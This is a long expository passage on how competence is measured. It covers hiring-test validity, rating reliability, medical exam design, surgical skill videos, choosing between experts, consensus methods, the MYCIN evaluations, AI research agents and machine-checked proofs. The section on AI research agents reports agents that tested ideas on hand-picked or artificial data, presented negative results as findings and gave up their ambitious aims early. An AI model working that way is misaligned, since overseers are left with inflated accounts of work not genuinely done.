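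Ability tests may also have become less useful as work has changed. Sackett, Demeke and colleagues (2023), in *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability*, combined 153 samples from this century, totalling 40,740 people, and found an observed validity of .16, or .22 after correction. One suggested reason is that fewer people now work in manufacturing and employers count teamwork as part of the job. Some critics suspected that the newer studies came disproportionately from researchers promoting rival methods, but a preliminary check by Sackett and colleagues didn't find this bias. Several of the critics continued the argument together in *In defence of cognitive ability testing* (Kulikowski, Cucina and colleagues, 2025). Both sides agree that ability tests are valuable for predicting how well people learn, so a company that spends heavily on training has a good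 reason to use them whichever estimate is right.

### Differences between settings, and combinations of methods

Results vary a lot around these averages. Structured interviews have an average correlation of .42 with job performance, but the middle 80 per cent of settings range from .18 to .66. If a company hires the top half of its applicants, 56 per cent of its hires will perform better than the median applicant at the low end of that range, and 73 per cent at the high end. The company usually doesn't know where in the range its own interview falls.

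Sackett and colleagues suggest several reasons for the spread. The term "structured interview" covers many kinds of interview, and some companies design theirs more carefully than others. Jobs differ, and so do researchers' measures of performance. Design quality does seem to matter for assessment centres, where candidates work through simulated tasks. Ratings there had higher validity when the assessors included both psychologists and managers. A cautious employer might prefer biodata to interviews because its low end is higher (.26 against .18), although its average is slightly lower. Sackett and colleagues recommend using the averages to decide which methods are worth trying, not to estimate how well a method will work in a particular company.

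They also point out that most employers combine methods. Across every combination of up to five common methods, the average validity was .47 with the revised figures and .51 with the older ones, a much smaller drop than for most single methods. A combination of six methods had a validity of .61, which means that if a company hired the top-scoring half of applicants, about 71 per cent of them would perform above the median. Leaving ability tests out of the six lowered validity by only .05, compared with .20 on the older figures.

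This is a good reason to think hiring tests still have value despite the revision. But .61 is optimistic in practice, because it depends on weighting the six methods in the way that best fits the averages, and one pair of critics doubted that any employer would use all six. Even at .61, nearly three in ten of the people hired would be below the median.

### Why the criterion limits what a test can show

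All these figures depend on the measure of job performance, which is usually a supervisor's rating. *Comparative analysis of the reliability of job performance ratings* (Viswesvaran, Ones and Schmidt, 1996) found an average correlation of .52 between two supervisors' overall ratings of the same workers. Fellow workers agreed with each other even less, and raters were more consistent with themselves than with other raters. Much of the error therefore comes from each rater's personal view of the worker, and asking the same supervisor more questions won't remove it.

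Most of the people behind the earlier figure of .52 came from one large study. Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *An Updated Meta-Analysis of the Interrater Reliability of Supervisory Performance Ratings*, used a method that stops large studies from dominating the average. Across 132 samples, they found an overall correlation of .65 between supervisors' ratings of the same person, with .57 for managers and .68 for other staff. They advise against using the overall figure because the correlation differs by type of job.

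Disagreement between supervisors puts a ceiling on how well any test can appear to work. Suppose a rating consists of the worker's real performance plus an error peculiar to the supervisor. If two supervisors' ratings correlate at .52, then 52 per cent of the variance in each rating comes from real performance, and a single rating correlates with real performance at √.52, or about .72. In general,

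observed r = true r × √(measurement reliability of the test × measurement reliability of the criterion)

Under the attenuation formula, a perfect test, with a true correlation of 1 and a reliability of 1, could correlate with one supervisor's ratings at only about .72. If the ratings' reliability is .65, as the newer estimate has it, the ceiling is about .81.

To estimate how well a method predicts real performance, researchers divide the observed correlation by the square root of the performance measure's reliability. The figures in the table above already include this correction. The 64 per cent for structured interviews is therefore the share of hires who would rank above the median if performance were measured without error. Sackett and colleagues assumed a reliability of .60 for most methods, so the correlation with a single supervisor's rating would be nearer .33, and a little over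 60 per cent of hires would be rated above the median.

A less reliable criterion produces a bigger correction, so Sackett and colleagues say that a cautious researcher with two estimates of agreement should use the higher one. In their own update, they raised the estimate for assessment centres from .29 to .33 because a 2022 conference version of Zhou's analysis put agreement about managers at .46. The published version puts agreement at .57, which would bring the estimate for assessment centres back down to about .30.

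The correction also assumes that whatever supervisors agree about is real performance and whatever they disagree about is error. But two supervisors who work different shifts may disagree because each has seen something true, and two who both overrate a confident talker will agree and be wrong. If the interviewer overrated that person too, the interview will look more valid than it is. This inflates the validity of a written job knowledge test less, so some of the interview's lead in the table might come from shared mistakes. The size of the effect is unknown, but it is a reason not to read much into the difference between .42 for the interview and .40 for the test.

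Some measures of job performance depend less on opinion. In one study of supermarket cashiers that Sackett and colleagues describe, the number of items processed per minute in one week correlated at .80 with the number in another, and combining four weeks of data gave a reliability of .95. Supervisors' ratings are far less reliable, though speed doesn't show whether a cashier is polite. In the 1980s the US Army had soldiers do set tasks, such as repairing a broken radio, while a trained observer ticked off each correct step.

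The radio test probably captures maximum performance, which is what soldiers can do when they try hard for a short time. A supervisor's rating is closer to typical performance, which also depends on how hard soldiers try from day to day. Maximum performance is better evidence of competence, since a soldier who never bothers to fix radios may still know how. An employer may care more about typical performance, and one number can't measure both. Critics of the revised figures point out that mental ability predicts how well people shoot a handgun better than it predicts supervisors' ratings. They see this as evidence against the ratings, and Sackett and colleagues accept that ratings may leave out important parts of performance. Other researchers have tried to avoid the problem with measures of expertise that need no criterion.

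### What people say about their own work

Workers' ratings of their own job performance agree only weakly with their supervisors' ratings, although self-ratings are easy to collect and workers have seen more of their own work than anybody else has. *Self-Other Agreement in Job Performance Ratings* (2009) reported an average correlation of .22 across 115 samples and 37,752 people, or .34 after correction for measurement error.

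Workers' self-ratings correlate weakly with supervisors' ratings partly because supervisors are poor judges too. But two supervisors agree with each other much better than either agrees with the worker, so supervisors' errors can't explain all of the weak correlation. Self-ratings also tend to be generous. In Western samples they were about a third of a standard deviation higher than supervisors' ratings, so the average self-rating was above roughly 63 per cent of supervisors' ratings. If all workers overrated themselves equally, an employer could subtract that amount from every self-rating. The correlation would stay the same, because the main problem is that self-ratings put workers in a different order from supervisors' ratings.

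### Why medical examinations use many cases

A doctor's accuracy in diagnosing one problem only weakly predicts his accuracy on another. Researchers found a correlation of about .1 to .3 between the two. Medical educators call this case specificity. They had once expected good doctors to have a general skill at solving clinical problems that would show up in case after case.

A weak correlation between single cases does not make examinations hopeless, because the accidents of individual cases tend to cancel when there are enough of them. If the average correlation between cases is r, the measurement reliability of a total score over n cases is

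n × r / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

If the correlation between cases is .2, one case has a measurement reliability of .20, five cases have .56, and twelve have .75. Medical and dental schools now use examinations in which each student moves through a series of stations, and might take a history from an actor at one and read an X-ray at another. The reported reliabilities are close to these predictions. *Assessment formats in dental medicine*, an overview of examination methods, gives a reliability of about .56 with fewer than ten stations and .74 with more. *Strengthening the planning and design of Objective Structured Clinical Examinations* recommends that these examinations have between 10 and 20 stations of five to ten minutes each.

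The quality of an examination depends on its tasks and examiners as well as the number of stations. A review of dental examinations, *Assessment architecture, scoring, and evidence of quality in objective structured clinical examinations*, found values from about .61 to .86 in the studies it cited as examples.

Despite the name "case specificity", students' performance may vary more between questions about the same case than from one case to another. Norman, Bordage and colleagues (2006), in *How specific is case specificity?*, analysed three Canadian examinations taken by 6,342 graduating medical students. Each examination had about 35 written cases, with one or more questions on each. About 80 per cent of the error variance came from differences between questions within a case. If students simply knew some illnesses and not others, they would have done consistently well or badly on all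 the questions about a case. But a student might make the right diagnosis and then choose the wrong treatment.

Norman and colleagues estimated that, for a fixed amount of examination time, measurement reliability would range only from about .54 with one question per case to about .58 with two or three. *Acceptability of the 8-case objective structured clinical examination of medical students*, a study from Korea, likewise found that differences between cases accounted for at most about 2 per cent of the variation in scores. With eight cases, its examination needed an average of more than 21 scored items per case to reach a reliability of .70. A patient who has seen a doctor make one correct diagnosis therefore learns even less about the doctor's competence than the phrase "case specificity" suggests, because the doctor may not treat the same illness equally well. The same caution applies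 when developers give machines examinations designed for humans.

### What surgeons can tell from a video

In *Surgical skill and complication rates after bariatric surgery*, Birkmeyer, Finks and colleagues (2013) asked 20 weight-loss surgeons in Michigan to each submit one video of themselves performing a keyhole gastric bypass. At least ten other surgeons, who didn't know who was operating, rated the technical skill in each video from 1 to 5, and the average ratings ranged from 2.6 to 4.8. The researchers then compared these ratings with the results for 10,343 patients in an audited register, adjusting for each patient's surgical risk.

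| Outcome | Lowest-rated quarter of surgeons | Highest-rated quarter of surgeons |
|---|---|---|
| Complications | 14.5% | 5.2% |
| Deaths | 0.26% | 0.05% |
| Further operations | 3.4% | 1.6% |
| Readmissions | 6.3% | 2.7% |
| Length of operation | 137 minutes | 98 minutes |

Patients of the lowest-rated surgeons had nearly three times as many complications. Having ten raters must have helped one video reveal so much more than one diagnosis does. If surgeons agree about a video only as well as Viswesvaran's supervisors agreed about workers, the average of ten ratings would still have a measurement reliability of about .92. The raters also watched each surgeon perform the same type of operation for which the researchers counted complications. And those counts came from an audited record of what happened to patients, so they didn't depend on the raters' opinions.

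The surgeons chose their own videos and presumably didn't send in their worst work. If anything, this makes the result more impressive, because the raters could still tell the surgeons apart when each was probably near their best.

The study included ten thousand patients but only five surgeons in each quarter, and the highly rated surgeons may also have had more practice or better teams. *Surgical skill in bariatric surgery* (Varban, Greenberg and colleagues, 2016), a later study from the same Michigan programme, reported that the top-rated surgeons did an average of 240 weight-loss operations a year and the bottom-rated ones 105. The extra practice may have made the top-rated surgeons more skilled, but a hospital that handles so many patients may also be better at looking after them. Neither study can separate these explanations.

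Varban and colleagues mainly tested whether ratings of surgeons performing a gastric bypass would predict their results in a related operation, the sleeve gastrectomy, in which the surgeon removes part of the stomach, and found that they did not. Complication rates were 5.7 per cent for the top-rated surgeons, 6.4 per cent for the middle group and 5.5 per cent for the bottom group. The top-rated surgeons were faster at the sleeve operation too, so some of their skill apparently carried over without making a measurable difference to complications.

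*Evaluating the Effect of Surgical Skill on Outcomes for Laparoscopic Sleeve Gastrectomy* found no significant effect of skill on overall complication rates, even though raters watched videos of the sleeve operation itself. Patients of the top-rated surgeons did have less bleeding and fewer blockages and repeat operations, but serious complications were very rare for every surgeon. If an operation usually goes well whoever performs it, complication rates are a poor measure of skill.

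A letter headed *Surgical Skill and Complication Rates after Bariatric Surgery* (2014) also questioned whether the result would hold for operations where techniques differ, since surgeons perform the gastric bypass in a fairly standard way. There is some evidence that ratings predict complications in other operations. *Video-based tools for surgical quality assessment of technical skills in laparoscopic procedures*, a systematic review, includes a study of 171 bowel operations in which raters passed or failed surgeons on the basis of two videos. Complications followed 8.7 per cent of operations by surgeons who passed and 25 per cent of those by surgeons who failed.

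The same review lists a follow-up of 3,631 gastric bypass patients that compared the highest-rated and lowest-rated surgeons on different outcomes. The higher-rated surgeons' patients were no more likely to recover from conditions such as diabetes and high blood pressure, and they did not lose more weight.

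## Judging expertise when there is no answer key

The Michigan researchers could check their video ratings of surgeons against an audited register of complications, but a patient who gets conflicting advice has no such record to consult. Suppose one heart surgeon tells her to have the operation now and another tells her to wait a year. She can't follow their reasoning about heart valves, and whichever advice she takes, she will never learn what would have happened if she had taken the other.

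### Choosing between two experts

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, calls this the novice/2-expert problem. He defines an expert as someone who has a large stock of true beliefs about a subject, far more than most people have, and can use it to answer new questions, whatever their reputation. Scientists can judge a colleague by comparing his opinions with their own, but a novice has no opinions on the subject that she would rely on.

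Goldman compares a novice faced with two disagreeing experts to a juror who hears two eyewitnesses contradict each other. The juror didn't see the crime, but he can find out whether each witness was there and has good eyesight. Goldman proposes five kinds of evidence for similar checks on experts: their arguments, the agreement of other experts, credentials, interests and biases, and track records.

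The patient could listen to the surgeons argue. She won't be able to assess most of their premises, but she may notice that one of them keeps answering objections while the other leaves them unanswered. Goldman counts this as indirect evidence of who knows more. It is fairly weak evidence, since some people are just quicker in a debate.

She could also ask more surgeons. Each further opinion multiplies the odds that the first surgeon is right by

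probability that the new surgeon agrees if the first is right / probability that she agrees if he is wrong

If these probabilities are 0.9 and 0.3, her agreement triples the odds. But if she trained under the first surgeon and repeats whatever he says, both probabilities are 1 and the odds don't change. Goldman concludes that a guru's thousand followers add no evidence beyond the guru's own opinion. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, replies that this isn't true in general and that Goldman's formal argument for it rests on an illegitimate assumption. Goldman's argument does seem to have a gap, because a follower may have chosen her guru carefully from among many. Her choice is then some evidence in his favour, even if she has agreed with everything he has said since.

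Credentials have much the same weakness as agreement, because a diploma records what other experts thought. They also tend not to distinguish between the two surgeons, since both are qualified.

Interests and biases are easier for an outsider to spot. If one surgeon earns a fee for each operation and another is on a salary, a patient has a reason to give less weight to the first surgeon's recommendation to operate. But if all surgeons share a bias, the patient has no unbiased surgeon to compare with. And a surgeon who profits from operating may still be right that the patient needs the operation.

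Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence of the five. He argues that a novice who can't judge an expert's present claims may still be able to judge past ones, because claims can become checkable with time. A novice can't follow an astronomer's calculation that there will be an eclipse on a certain day, but on that day she can go outside and look. A surgeon's advice is harder to check this way, because each patient experiences the outcome of only one option.

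*No Trespassing!*, a later critique, proposes abandoning Goldman's problem altogether, but it agrees with him that a novice has very little hope of settling the experts' dispute herself.

### Whether experts know which of them is best

The surgeons' colleagues may know whom to believe. *Expert Status and Performance* (Burgman, McBride and colleagues, 2011) tested this idea on 123 experts in fields such as medicine, animal health and ecology, at six workshops in Australia and New Zealand. The participants briefly described their training and experience to each other. Each then privately scored everyone in the room, including themselves, from 0 to 10 on how well that person would answer a set of factual questions about their field.

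The organisers took the questions from sources such as unpublished experiments and regulators' databases, so there was an answer key that the participants hadn't seen. For each quantity, participants gave a lowest value, a highest value, a best guess, and their confidence that the truth lay inside the range. Then they looked at each other's answers, discussed them in most workshops, and answered again in private.

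The experts largely agreed on who would do well. People's scores for themselves correlated at .85 with the average score from their peers, even though most participants in some workshops were strangers. In every workshop, peers gave higher scores to people with more years of experience. But the correlation between these scores and accuracy ranged from −.22 to .39 before discussion and from −.12 to .47 afterwards (a positive figure means that people with higher scores were more accurate). None of the twelve correlations was statistically significant. Burgman and colleagues conclude that the only way to find the accurate people is to test them.

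That conclusion is a little too strong for the data. The groups had between 13 and 25 members, and in a group of 20 a correlation has to reach about .44 to be statistically significant. The average correlation, weighted by group size, is about .18 in both rounds, with the higher-status experts more accurate. Each person also answered only five to ten questions, and the medical examinations showed how noisy a score from so few cases can be. If accuracy carried over from question to question as weakly as it does between medical cases, the true correlation might be nearer .24. Status among colleagues probably does predict accuracy, but much less well than the colleagues believed.

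In every workshop, average accuracy improved after the participants saw or discussed each other's answers. The group's average answer was then about as good as the best-regarded member's answer, and often much better. This comparison somewhat favors the group, because it apparently uses that member's answers from before the discussion.

### The Cochran-Weiss-Shanteau index

Burgman and colleagues needed an answer key to test their experts. Weiss and Shanteau (2003), in *Empirical assessment of expertise*, proposed a measure that uses only the judge's own ratings. They argue that any expert judge must do two things. He must discriminate, which means giving different ratings to cases that differ, and he must be consistent, which means giving similar ratings to similar cases. Either is easy by itself. A judge who rates everything 5 is perfectly consistent, and one who picks numbers out of a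 hat gives plenty of different ratings. The Cochran-Weiss-Shanteau index therefore divides one by the other:

index = variance between ratings of different cases / variance between repeated ratings of the same case

Suppose three judges each rate the severity of three patients' heart disease twice, on a scale from 1 to 10, without remembering their first ratings.

| | Patient 1 | Patient 2 | Patient 3 | Index |
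|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 2, 3 | 5, 6 | 8, 9 | 36 |
| Judge B | 5, 7 | 4, 6 | 6, 8 | 1 |
| Judge C | 8, 9 | 5, 6 | 2, 3 | 36 |

Judge A's average ratings are 2.5, 5.5 and 8.5, and their variance is 9. The formula doubles this to 18, because each average comes from two ratings and an average varies less than a single rating does. The two ratings of each patient differ by 1, so the variance within each pair is 0.5. Dividing 18 by 0.5 gives an index of 36. Judge B's averages are 6, 5 and 7, with a variance of 1, which doubles to 2. His repeated ratings differ by 2, so the variance within each pair is also 2, and his index is 1.

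B's ratings look like noise. If a judge rated three patients twice each and his ratings were only normally distributed noise, he would score 1 or more nearly half the time. He would reach 36 only about once in 125 attempts, so A is almost certainly responding to something about the patients.

Researchers have tested the index on tasks with known right answers, to see whether it identified the people who performed well. In one experiment, 20 students added and multiplied pairs of numbers in their heads after seeing each pair for a few seconds. Their rankings by the index and by accuracy were moderately correlated, at .46. In another, 12 experienced golfers each hit 42 putts at a target between 1.2 and 1.5 metres away. The researchers calculated the index from how far the ball travelled, without using the position of the target, and it still correlated with accuracy at .68. With only 12 golfers,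 the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about .2 to .9.

In simulated air traffic control, the index fell when controllers had more planes to handle. During training, it kept rising after cruder measures, such as the number of accidents, had stopped improving. But the researchers had to decide which aspect of performance to analyse. They eventually chose the time planes took to pass through a sector, and someone with no knowledge of air traffic control might have chosen a worse measure.

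The index can give a high score to a judge who is wrong. Judge C's ratings are A's in reverse order, so if A is right, C thinks the sickest patient is the healthiest, yet he also scores 36. A doctor who rated the severity of heart disease by the patient's height would score high too. Weiss accepts that a high score doesn't prove someone is an expert, though an expert should score high.

The problem is worse with machines. Many programs always give the same output for the same input, so their repeated ratings have no variance. Calculating the index then means dividing by zero, which makes it effectively infinite for any such program that gives at least two patients different ratings, even one that rates patients by height. A tester could learn more by changing details that shouldn't matter, such as the order of the symptoms or the patient's name, and treating the altered case as a repeat.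 This would expose a program that responds to irrelevant details, as long as the tester knows enough medicine to recognize them.

### Consensus methods

In the golf experiment, the researchers also compared each golfer's putts with the group's average putt from the same spot. This measure correlated at .89 with accuracy, even better than the index. Consensus methods build on this idea. If several people are trying to report the same truth and make their mistakes independently, those who know more will tend to agree with each other more than those who know less do.

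The simplest case is a set of yes-or-no questions. Suppose three radiologists look at the same X-rays and say whether a bone is broken. Define each one's edge over guessing as twice their accuracy minus 1, so that someone who is right 90 per cent of the time has an edge of .8 and someone who tosses a coin has an edge of 0. If their mistakes are independent, and they are no more likely to miss a break than to see one that isn't there, then for any two of them

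2 × (rate of agreement) − 1 = first edge × second edge

Say that Ann and Ben agree on 74 per cent of the X-rays, Ann and Cal on 66 per cent, and Ben and Cal on 62 per cent. The three products are .48, .32 and .24. Ann's edge squared is .48 × .32 / .24, or .64, so her edge is .8 and her accuracy is 90 per cent. The same calculation gives 80 per cent for Ben and 70 per cent for Cal. Nobody had to know which bones were broken. (The agreement rates would be identical if the three were right 10, 20 and 30 per cent of the time, so one has to assume that they beat a coin.)

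Lee, Steyvers and colleagues (2012), in *Inferring Expertise in Knowledge and Prediction Ranking Tasks*, applied a more elaborate version to 70 students who put lists in order, for example ten American cities by population. Their model assumes that all the students have the same rough idea of where each city belongs on the scale, with random variation that is larger for some students than for others. A student with little variation usually produces an order close to the shared one. The researchers estimated the shared positions and each student's variation together, using only the students' answers.

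The estimated blur correlated with the students' actual errors at between .78 and .95 on five of the six general-knowledge lists, and at .56 on the sixth, the populations of world cities. The students' own ratings of their knowledge beforehand were much less useful, with correlations no stronger than .28 on these lists, and their confidence afterwards was only somewhat better. The method also works for events that haven't happened yet. When students predicted the final order of the 32 teams in an American football season, the estimates from agreement correlated at .72 with the students' eventual errors. The correlation was only .40 when they predicted the order in which contestants would leave a television show.

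*Assessing rater performance without a 'gold standard' using consensus theory* (1997) describes a similar test on elbow X-rays, where follow-up data could confirm or correct the readings. In 1,200 simulated data sets, the estimates also held up when raters leaned towards one answer, provided that the raters were highly competent. This condition is a problem because the method is meant to measure that competence.

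Shared errors are a more serious problem. Suppose Ben and Cal learned from the same teacher, are both right 70 per cent of the time, and make exactly the same mistakes. Ann is right 90 per cent of the time and makes her mistakes independently. She agrees with each of them on 66 per cent of the X-rays, and they agree with each other on all of them. The products are .32, .32 and 1. The formula gives Ben and Cal an accuracy of 100 per cent and Ann 66 per cent. It therefore ranks the best radiologist last, and collecting more X-rays won't correct the error.

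Lee and colleagues say their method is unlikely to work if most people's knowledge is fundamentally wrong, or if there are several justified answers. This is the same problem as in Goldman's guru example. The formula assumes that Ben and Cal are independent witnesses, but they are closer to one witness who speaks twice. Several copies of the same program would be an extreme case, and even different programs may have learned the same mistakes from the same material.

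### Three evaluations of MYCIN

Researchers at Stanford University developed MYCIN in the 1970s to advise doctors on treating serious infections. The program applied rules based on specialists' knowledge and often had to recommend drugs before the laboratory had identified the organism responsible. *The Problem of Evaluation*, a chapter in the 1984 book about the project, describes three attempts to measure how good its advice was.

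The researchers considered two possible answer keys and rejected both. The first was the organism that the laboratory eventually found. It seemed unfair to call MYCIN's advice wrong if it covered the four likeliest bacteria and the infection came from a rare fifth that no specialist would have expected. The second was whether patients recovered, but some patients die after the best available treatment and others get better after the wrong one. So the researchers counted MYCIN's advice as correct if it matched the experts' advice, even when both were wrong.

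Edward Shortliffe reported the first evaluation in 1974. He had asked five infectious disease specialists at Stanford to review the program's advice on 15 patients, and they approved of just under 75 per cent of it. They complained that they couldn't get a feel for a patient from a printout. They also worked where the program was built, and seemed to be judging it by different, perhaps stricter, standards than they would have applied to a human consultant.

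In the second evaluation, ten specialists, five from outside Stanford, received the patients' charts. Some took over a year to return their forms. MYCIN's rules had improved considerably in the meantime, but approval was again about 75 per cent. One specialist objected that you would have to see the patient to judge how sick he was, though that specialist was judging MYCIN's advice from a chart.

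The researchers were disappointed because they had wanted a majority of experts to approve the advice in at least 90 per cent of cases before doctors used the program. But they did not know what a good human specialist would have scored on the same test.

*An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) reports the third evaluation of MYCIN. A physician who didn't know how MYCIN worked chose ten difficult meningitis cases with a variety of causes from a county hospital's records. MYCIN, five members of the Stanford faculty, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student each prescribed treatment from the same written summaries. The humans could consult any books and take as long as they wanted. Including the treatment the patient had actually received, there were ten prescriptions for each case.

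Eight specialists from other institutions, who had all published on meningitis, then rated the prescriptions. The prescriptions came in random order and a standard format, and the specialists didn't know that a computer had written some of them. They first wrote down their own choice of treatment, then marked each prescription as equivalent to it, an acceptable alternative, or not acceptable. In the table, the first two ratings count as approval.

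| Prescriber | Approval across 80 ratings | Cases where most specialists approved (of 10) | Cases where treatment missed a treatable organism (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 65% | 7 | 0 |
| Five faculty members | 55.5% on average (42.5% to 62.5%) | 3 to 5 | 0 or 1 each |
| Research fellow | 60% | 5 | 1 |
| Treatment actually given | 57.5% | 7 | 0 |
| Resident | 45% | 3 | 1 |
| Medical student | 30% | 1 | 3 |

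MYCIN had the highest approval, but it led the best faculty member by only 52 favourable ratings to 50, which is no real difference with ten cases. Yu and colleagues found that the specialists who rated the ten prescribers did not consider them all equally good, but with the student at 30 per cent, that finding is little help in comparing MYCIN with the faculty. The researchers sensibly concluded that MYCIN was comparable to the Stanford specialists at this particular task.

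The task was also narrower than treating meningitis, because somebody else had examined the patients and written up the findings, and MYCIN only had to choose the drugs.

### What the experts' disagreement did to the result

A further analysis of the meningitis ratings in the 1984 chapter gives reason to doubt that experts can serve as an answer key. On average, two specialists agreed 59 per cent of the time about whether a prescription was acceptable. The specialists approved slightly more than half the prescriptions overall, so two people approving at random at that rate would have agreed about 50 per cent of the time. On 53 of the 100 prescriptions, neither side had a two-thirds majority.

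The specialists sometimes contradicted themselves too. In 15 of the 800 ratings, a specialist rejected a treatment identical to the one he had just recommended. In another 22, a specialist gave different verdicts on the same treatment for the same patient. The researchers suspected that some specialists had paid attention to doses, which they were supposed to ignore.

This disagreement limited how high anyone could score. In one case MYCIN and four of the eight specialists prescribed penicillin alone. The other four specialists wanted a second drug as well and marked penicillin alone as unacceptable. No prescription was likely to satisfy all eight, and the case counted as one of MYCIN's three failures to win a majority. The 90 per cent target had been unrealistic. Without the human prescribers for comparison, a score of 65 per cent would have made the program seem mediocre.

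Disagreement among the specialists also pushes scores together. If they had agreed only half the time, every prescriber would have scored close to 50 per cent, and the test could not have distinguished the professor from the student. Using eight specialists helped. Correcting the 59 per cent for chance and applying the formula for adding cases to an examination gives a reliability of only about .18 for a single specialist's verdict on a prescription, but about .63 for eight combined. That was enough to place the student last, but far too low to rank MYCIN against the best of the faculty.

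The researchers found no pattern that explained the disagreement. It wasn't due to a few strange cases or to some specialists being stricter than others, and there was only a slight sign of rival schools of thought. They also scored each specialist's own prescriptions by the other specialists' ratings. The specialists averaged about 70 per cent, and half of them scored higher than MYCIN. The comparison may not have been fair, because the specialists could have looked at the ten prescriptions before writing their own.

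Approval didn't track effectiveness very closely. The faculty member with the lowest approval chose drugs that would have worked in all ten cases, while the two with the highest approval each missed an organism. The doctors who actually treated these patients also covered every organism, but they did so by giving two or three drugs in eight cases, six of which needed one drug or none. Scoring only whether the drugs worked would have rewarded this overtreatment. The specialists' opinions were a poor measure, but they reflected overtreatment, which the laboratory results left out.

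A majority of experts approved MYCIN's advice in about 75 per cent of cases when they knew it came from a computer, and in 70 per cent when they didn't. So there is no sign that prejudice had lowered the program's ratings, though the diseases differed and ten cases are too few to settle the question. The third evaluation did clearly add a comparison with people.

### Research by AI agents

The MYCIN specialists judged short lists of drugs. Research papers are harder to judge, partly because conference reviewers also disagree about them. The machine-learning conference NeurIPS has twice had two committees review the same submissions. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) report in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the process had been rerun.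 A company that wants to show that its AI agent can do research can also submit many papers and announce only the acceptances.

Kirgis and colleagues tried what they call a shadow evaluation. They took two NeurIPS submissions that weren't yet public and gave each paper's central question to an AI agent running on Anthropic's Opus 4.8 model. The agent had six days, $3,000 of model credit, further credit for computing, and web access. It couldn't look up the answer, because nobody had published it. The original authors, who had spent months on the same question, then graded the agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

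They rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, and said they were confident or certain. The agents had done all the engineering without human help and had proposed research directions much like the authors' own. But they tested their ideas on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets, then presented the negative results as real findings. They abandoned their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours. When automated reviewers criticised a paper, the agents mostly added caveats. Both finished with more than half of the model credit unspent. A second trial on one of the questions, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different software around it, had similar results.

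This is expert opinion of very high quality, but the design lacks blinded grading and a human comparison, both of which MYCIN's evaluators had learned to insist on. The graders knew that a machine had written the papers. They may also have preferred their own way of answering the question, as Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge. Nobody asked a good graduate student to answer the same question in six days and had the authors grade that paper too, so it's hard to say how much of the failure was due to the deadline.

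The verdict probably holds despite these objections. Some of the faults, such as exceeding the page limit or leaving the budget unspent, aren't matters of taste. Automated reviews of the agents' drafts had also raised many of the same complaints and never recommended acceptance, though how far to trust a language model as a grader is a separate question. The authors' knowledge of the source would be much more worrying if they had scored the papers just below the threshold, and the design would be much less convincing if it produced a narrow acceptance.

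Two papers is a very small sample, and results in this area can go out of date in months. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the exercise with more papers and newer models. Each paper needs days of work from one of the few people who understand the question, and that is hard to avoid.

### Machine-checked proofs

Nobody needs to understand a mathematical question to check its answer if the proof is written in a formal language that a program called a proof assistant, such as Lean, can read. The statement and every step are then strings of symbols, and the program checks that each step follows from earlier ones by one of a fixed set of rules. In many proof assistants, a small core program called the kernel does the final checking. Because the kernel will reject a proof with a gap in it, the software that found the proof can be complicated or unreliable.

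Proof assistants make the clearest difference when human referees can't fully check a proof. In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which says that the way grocers stack oranges is the densest possible. The proof relied on long computer calculations, and after years of work the referees reported that they were 99 per cent certain it was correct but couldn't check everything. Hales and his collaborators then spent more than a decade writing a formal version. They finished it in 2014, and proof assistants checked all of it.

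A person still has to judge whether the formal statement means what it seems to mean. In Lean, for example, subtraction on the whole numbers from 0 upwards stops at 0, so 3 − 5 equals 0. A theorem that uses this subtraction can be valid but not the one its author intended. A statement can also include an assumption that nothing satisfies, which makes it true but empty. Someone competent therefore has to read the definitions and the statement, though this is usually far less work than reading the proof. They also have to check that the proof adds no axioms of its own, and to trust the kernel, which is small enough for other people to inspect or rewrite.

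Proof checking can't settle most of what the two surgeons or the MYCIN specialists disagreed about. It can't determine which infection a patient has or whether a theorem was worth proving. The reviewers who rejected the agents' papers objected to the choice of data and to conclusions that didn't follow from the evidence, and no one knows how to write those objections as rules for a proof checker.

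Where formal proof checking does apply, it removes Goldman's problem almost completely. He imagines a stranger in the street who states a sophisticated mathematical proposition. Whether you should believe it, he says, depends partly on whether the stranger is a mathematics professor or a nine-year-old. But if the stranger hands you a formal proof that passes the checker, and you have read the statement carefully, it doesn't matter whether the proof came from the professor, the child, or a machine that had been wrong about everything else.

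## What tests of machine competence measure

A proof checker checks every step of the work that someone wants to rely on, but an examination can only test a sample of what a candidate will have to do. A law graduate answers questions for a few days, and based on her answers the state lets her take on cases that no examiner ever saw. Using a machine's test score to judge what it can do elsewhere requires the same kind of inference, but much of what makes that inference safe for the graduate comes from facts about people.

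### Human examinations given to machines

A bar examination doesn't test whether a candidate can tell that a client is frightened, notice that a contract is missing a page, or look something up when she isn't sure. Examiners can leave out such abilities because nearly everyone who learns the law already has them, so a pass is evidence of these abilities as well as of legal knowledge. A program might answer the same questions correctly and have none of these abilities.

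Davis makes this argument in general terms in *Using human skills taxonomies and tests as measures of artificial intelligence*, a chapter published by the OECD. Test designers write human tests to tell people apart, and they calibrate the difficulty of the questions on people. Davis gives the example of a program that may be able to answer a New York school examination question about what happens to the particles in a block of iron when it melts, but not say whether a watermelon can be folded. No examiner would ask a teenager the second question. Human tests also give no credit for "I don't know", though in real work it often matters that someone recognises the limits of their knowledge.

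Davis also warns that machines make rare errors so grotesque that no person would make them. A test of ordinary length will probably miss them. If a program gives a disastrous answer to one question in 1,000, it has about an 82 per cent chance of giving none on a 200-question test.

The programs Davis describes date from about 2020, and today's may not fail on his watermelon example. His point about evidence is less dated. Psychologists trust structured interviews as much as they do because they have compared many workers' interview scores with their later performance. Those comparisons don't show how machines with the same scores would perform, so researchers would have to repeat them with machines.

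The roboticist Rodney Brooks writes in *Rodney Brooks’ Three Laws of Artificial Intelligence* that people who see a machine perform a task immediately and unknowingly credit it with the general competence of a person who could do the same. He thinks their estimate is usually far too high. In *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations*, Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) quote a similar remark from a 2023 interview with him, and add that machines generally can't report the limits of their own competence either. Brooks also says that language models cannot reason at all, but that doesn't follow from his rule. If success at one task is weak evidence of competence at others, the machine may or may not have that competence.

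### When the test conditions cause the failure
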